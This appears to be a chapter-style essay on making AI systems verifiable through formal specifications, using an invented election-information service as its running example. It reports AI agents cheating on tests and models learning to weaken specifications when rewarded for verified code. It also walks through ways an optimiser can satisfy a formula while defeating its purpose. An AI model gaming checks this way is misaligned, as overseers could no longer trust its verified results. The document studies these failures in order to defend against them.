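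An AI system writing a specification can also copy mistakes from the program it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a requirement together with a C program that might be wrong. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were faulty, and a faithful specification should make verification fail on those. Each model wrote a demonstrably faithful specification for only about a quarter of them. With GPT-5.5, 33 faulty programs passed verification, 6 because the specification was too weak and 27 because it repeated the program's mistake.

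Wang and colleagues tried having models work out the requirement before looking at the program, but the number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. They had switched off the models' thinking mode, which probably lowered all the scores.

These are the easier cases, because the researchers could test every task against a definite right answer, which a requirement like "Do not mislead the public" does not have.

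### Specifications that are true and empty

A specification is vacuous if a system can satisfy it without doing anything useful. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The proof that the program meets the specification is valid, but the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

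Human experts can overlook the problem. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of tasks in which AI writes code along with its proof, included a manual check of some translated specifications. A handful had trivial solutions, some because an AI translation had lost content and others because the human original was incomplete.

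Logical implications often cause the problem. Take the earlier rule that the service must switch off within an hour whenever the network's estimate of misled voters, m̂, reaches 0.05:

G≤8 weeks ( m̂ ≥ 0.05 → F≤1 hour off )

An "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. So if m̂ never rises above 0.04 in the world model, the verifier returns YES even for a service with no off switch.

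Engineers can catch this with a mutation test, in which they change something and see whether the verdict changes. For example, they could delete the off switch from the model. If the verifier still returns YES, the formula isn't checking the switch. Bisharat and colleagues applied similar checks to 300 answers from three leading models. The model checker had accepted 30 of them, or 10%. Only 12 described a system that did anything and also checked a property of its behaviour. In a stricter test, they replaced the property with the word TRUE and could show that the property mattered in only 5 answers, or 1.7% of the 300. That figure is a lower bound, because they could not apply the test to 12 of the 30.

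### Reviewing a specification

As Lahiri puts it, only the user can say whether a specification is right, but reviewers can make the user's job easier.

Amster and colleagues check a formula by translating it back into plain English. One AI model describes the formula without seeing the original requirement, so the requirement can't influence the description. A second model compares the description with the requirement. On 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, this method scored 88% to 93%, averaging the share of matching pairs it accepted and the share of mismatched pairs it rejected. A single model that saw both texts at once scored 80% to 84%. The advantage mostly disappeared with the strongest judging model they tried, which scored 91% to 95% when it saw both texts at once.

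For the election formula, a blind translation might read: "With probability at least 99.9%, fewer than a tenth of eligible voters hold a false belief about when or where to vote at any time in the eight weeks." An official who had asked for a service that doesn't mislead the public would notice that the formula allows 9% of eligible voters to hold false beliefs, counts false beliefs that the service did not cause, and leaves out voters who have no idea when to vote.

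AI reviewers do much worse when a specification has several faults or depends on its context. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) had experts mark every mismatch between 460 mathematical statements and their formal versions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at locating faults, found every fault in 34.3% of the faulty items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more faults. When the researchers withheld the surrounding text needed to settle what a statement meant, the model recognised in 24 of 85 cases that the question could no longer be decided. In most of the others it gave a definite verdict that the evidence couldn't support. Amster and colleagues reported higher scores, but they used short texts, and in two of their four languages most of the planted faults were plain negations. The election formula depends heavily on context,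 so the results of Feng and colleagues are probably the better guide.

A tool can ask people about specific cases instead of asking them to read a formula. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs give different outputs. If a user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every program that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small, but the method suits people who can't read formulas. For example, an electoral official can say whether a voter who was given the wrong closing time has been misled without knowing what F≤8 weeks means.

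ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme funds tools of this kind under TA1.3. In the programme thesis, Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people then have to audit carefully. She wants elicitation tools that help people put their goals into words, even when the relevant knowledge is tacit or spread across several parties. Auditing tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

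The February 2025 call for proposals from the programme, which Ammann now directs, offered £14.2 million for this work and the software behind it. One suggested tool would show people examples of how events could unfold in a system with a proven guarantee, so that they could check whether the guarantee made sense. For the election, it might show a run in which m stays at 9.9% for eight weeks and the service passes. Most officials would see at once that they had not meant to allow this. But ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from other teams in the programme, which are mostly made up of specialists, so a tool could get good reviews and still be useless to a citizens' panel.

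### Goodhart's law

A formula that passes review may still fail once someone starts optimising against it, because a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target (Goodhart's law). Suppose the company behind the election service wants voters to ask as many questions as possible and can choose among four versions of the service. The figures are invented, and u is the share of voters who, in the last week, have no belief about when or where to vote.

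| Version | Highest m | u | Questions per voter | Meets the original formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answers | 4% | 3% | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong dates | 15% | 2% | 3 | No |
| Vague answers | 2% | 40% | 6 | Yes |
| Right dates, false passport rule | 2% | 3% | 4 | Yes |

The company picks the vague version, where people read that sources differ and they should check again later. Hardly any voters end up with a false belief, because 40% of them end up with no belief. If the company had no interest in the number of questions, it might well have offered clear answers, and nobody would have discovered the flaw in the formula.

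The natural repair is to replace m with m + u. But eight weeks before an election many people haven't looked up their polling station, so m + u may exceed 10% on the first day whatever the service does. The new condition should apply only in the last week:

P≤0.001 [ F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.10) or F7–8 weeks (m + u ≥ 0.10) ]

The vague version now fails, so the company switches to the version that gives everyone the right date and place but says they need a passport to vote. If this is false, many voters will stay at home, but m doesn't count the error, because it isn't about when or where to vote.

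Even if officials extended m to cover beliefs about how to vote, the company could still send people true reports of long queues at their polling station. Nobody would believe anything false, but some people would decide not to vote. To forbid that, the formula would have to compare turnout with what it would have been without the service, which requires the same kind of causal model as the definitions of harm.

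An easier trick is possible if officials estimate m from a survey. A service that could identify the 2,000 people on the panel could correct only those people and leave the other 49,998,000 alone.

AI systems do exploit such gaps in tests, as the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments did. There is less evidence that they exploit gaps in formal specifications. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, a 2025 system whose developers added a step that tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, because a model rewarded for verified code would otherwise learn to weaken the specification. Wang and colleagues had models revise their specifications after feedback from the verifier. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications for faulty programs peaked after the first revision and then fell. The overall drop was small, from 256 faithful specifications before any revision to 251 at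 the end, but the other two models improved with the same feedback.

### Keeping some specifications secret

Human developers can unintentionally overfit to a specification. Critch and Krueger compare this to machine learning, where engineers test a model on data that wasn't used to train it, because a model that has merely memorised its training data does badly on new data. Similarly, developers who have every formal check from the start can fix whatever the checks detect and overlook everything else. For very high-stakes systems, Critch and Krueger want testers always to withhold some criteria from the design process and use them in the final decision about deployment. The same reasoning underlies their suggestion, described earlier, that testers keep detailed models of people secret.

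A hidden check would have helped in the election example. If officials had published only the limit on m and withheld a check on beliefs about passports, the fourth version would have met the published limit but failed the hidden check.

Hidden checks become less effective with repeated use, though. If the tester explains why a service failed, the check is no longer hidden. If the tester gives only a pass or a fail, the company can still change one thing at a time and resubmit, and after twenty attempts it may have a good idea of what the check contains. Testers would have to limit resubmissions or keep writing new checks.

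The public has strong reasons to want the criteria published. ARIA's call for proposals requires teams to release their TA1.3 work under open licences. The long-term aim is a platform where many parties can verify that AI systems comply with international norms, and the call describes openness as critical for justified trust. The case is stronger for elections, because a government with secret tests could fail a service that its opponents' supporters rely on, and nobody outside could show that the test was unfair. A company with an honest product would also have no way to appeal.

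The easier it is to satisfy a criterion without doing what it was for, the more secrecy it needs. Publishing the definition of differential privacy and the value of ε doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the inequality already covers every possible result and every attacker. A list of 500 test questions, however, only samples what voters might ask, so it loses most of its value once the company has seen it.

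An electoral office could therefore publish the requirement, the formula and the limits, but withhold the test questions, the names on the survey panel and any detailed model of how voters read. It could release the questions after polling day. To prove that it had not changed them, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file beforehand. This short code would no longer match the file if anyone edited a word.

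Critch and Krueger would go further than this and keep some of the criteria themselves secret. The office might get closer to that by publishing a broad rule in ordinary words, such as "the service must not discourage people from voting", and keeping its formal versions secret until the election is over. Companies would then know what the office expected, but outsiders could not check whether the secret formulas matched the published words until it was too late to correct them.
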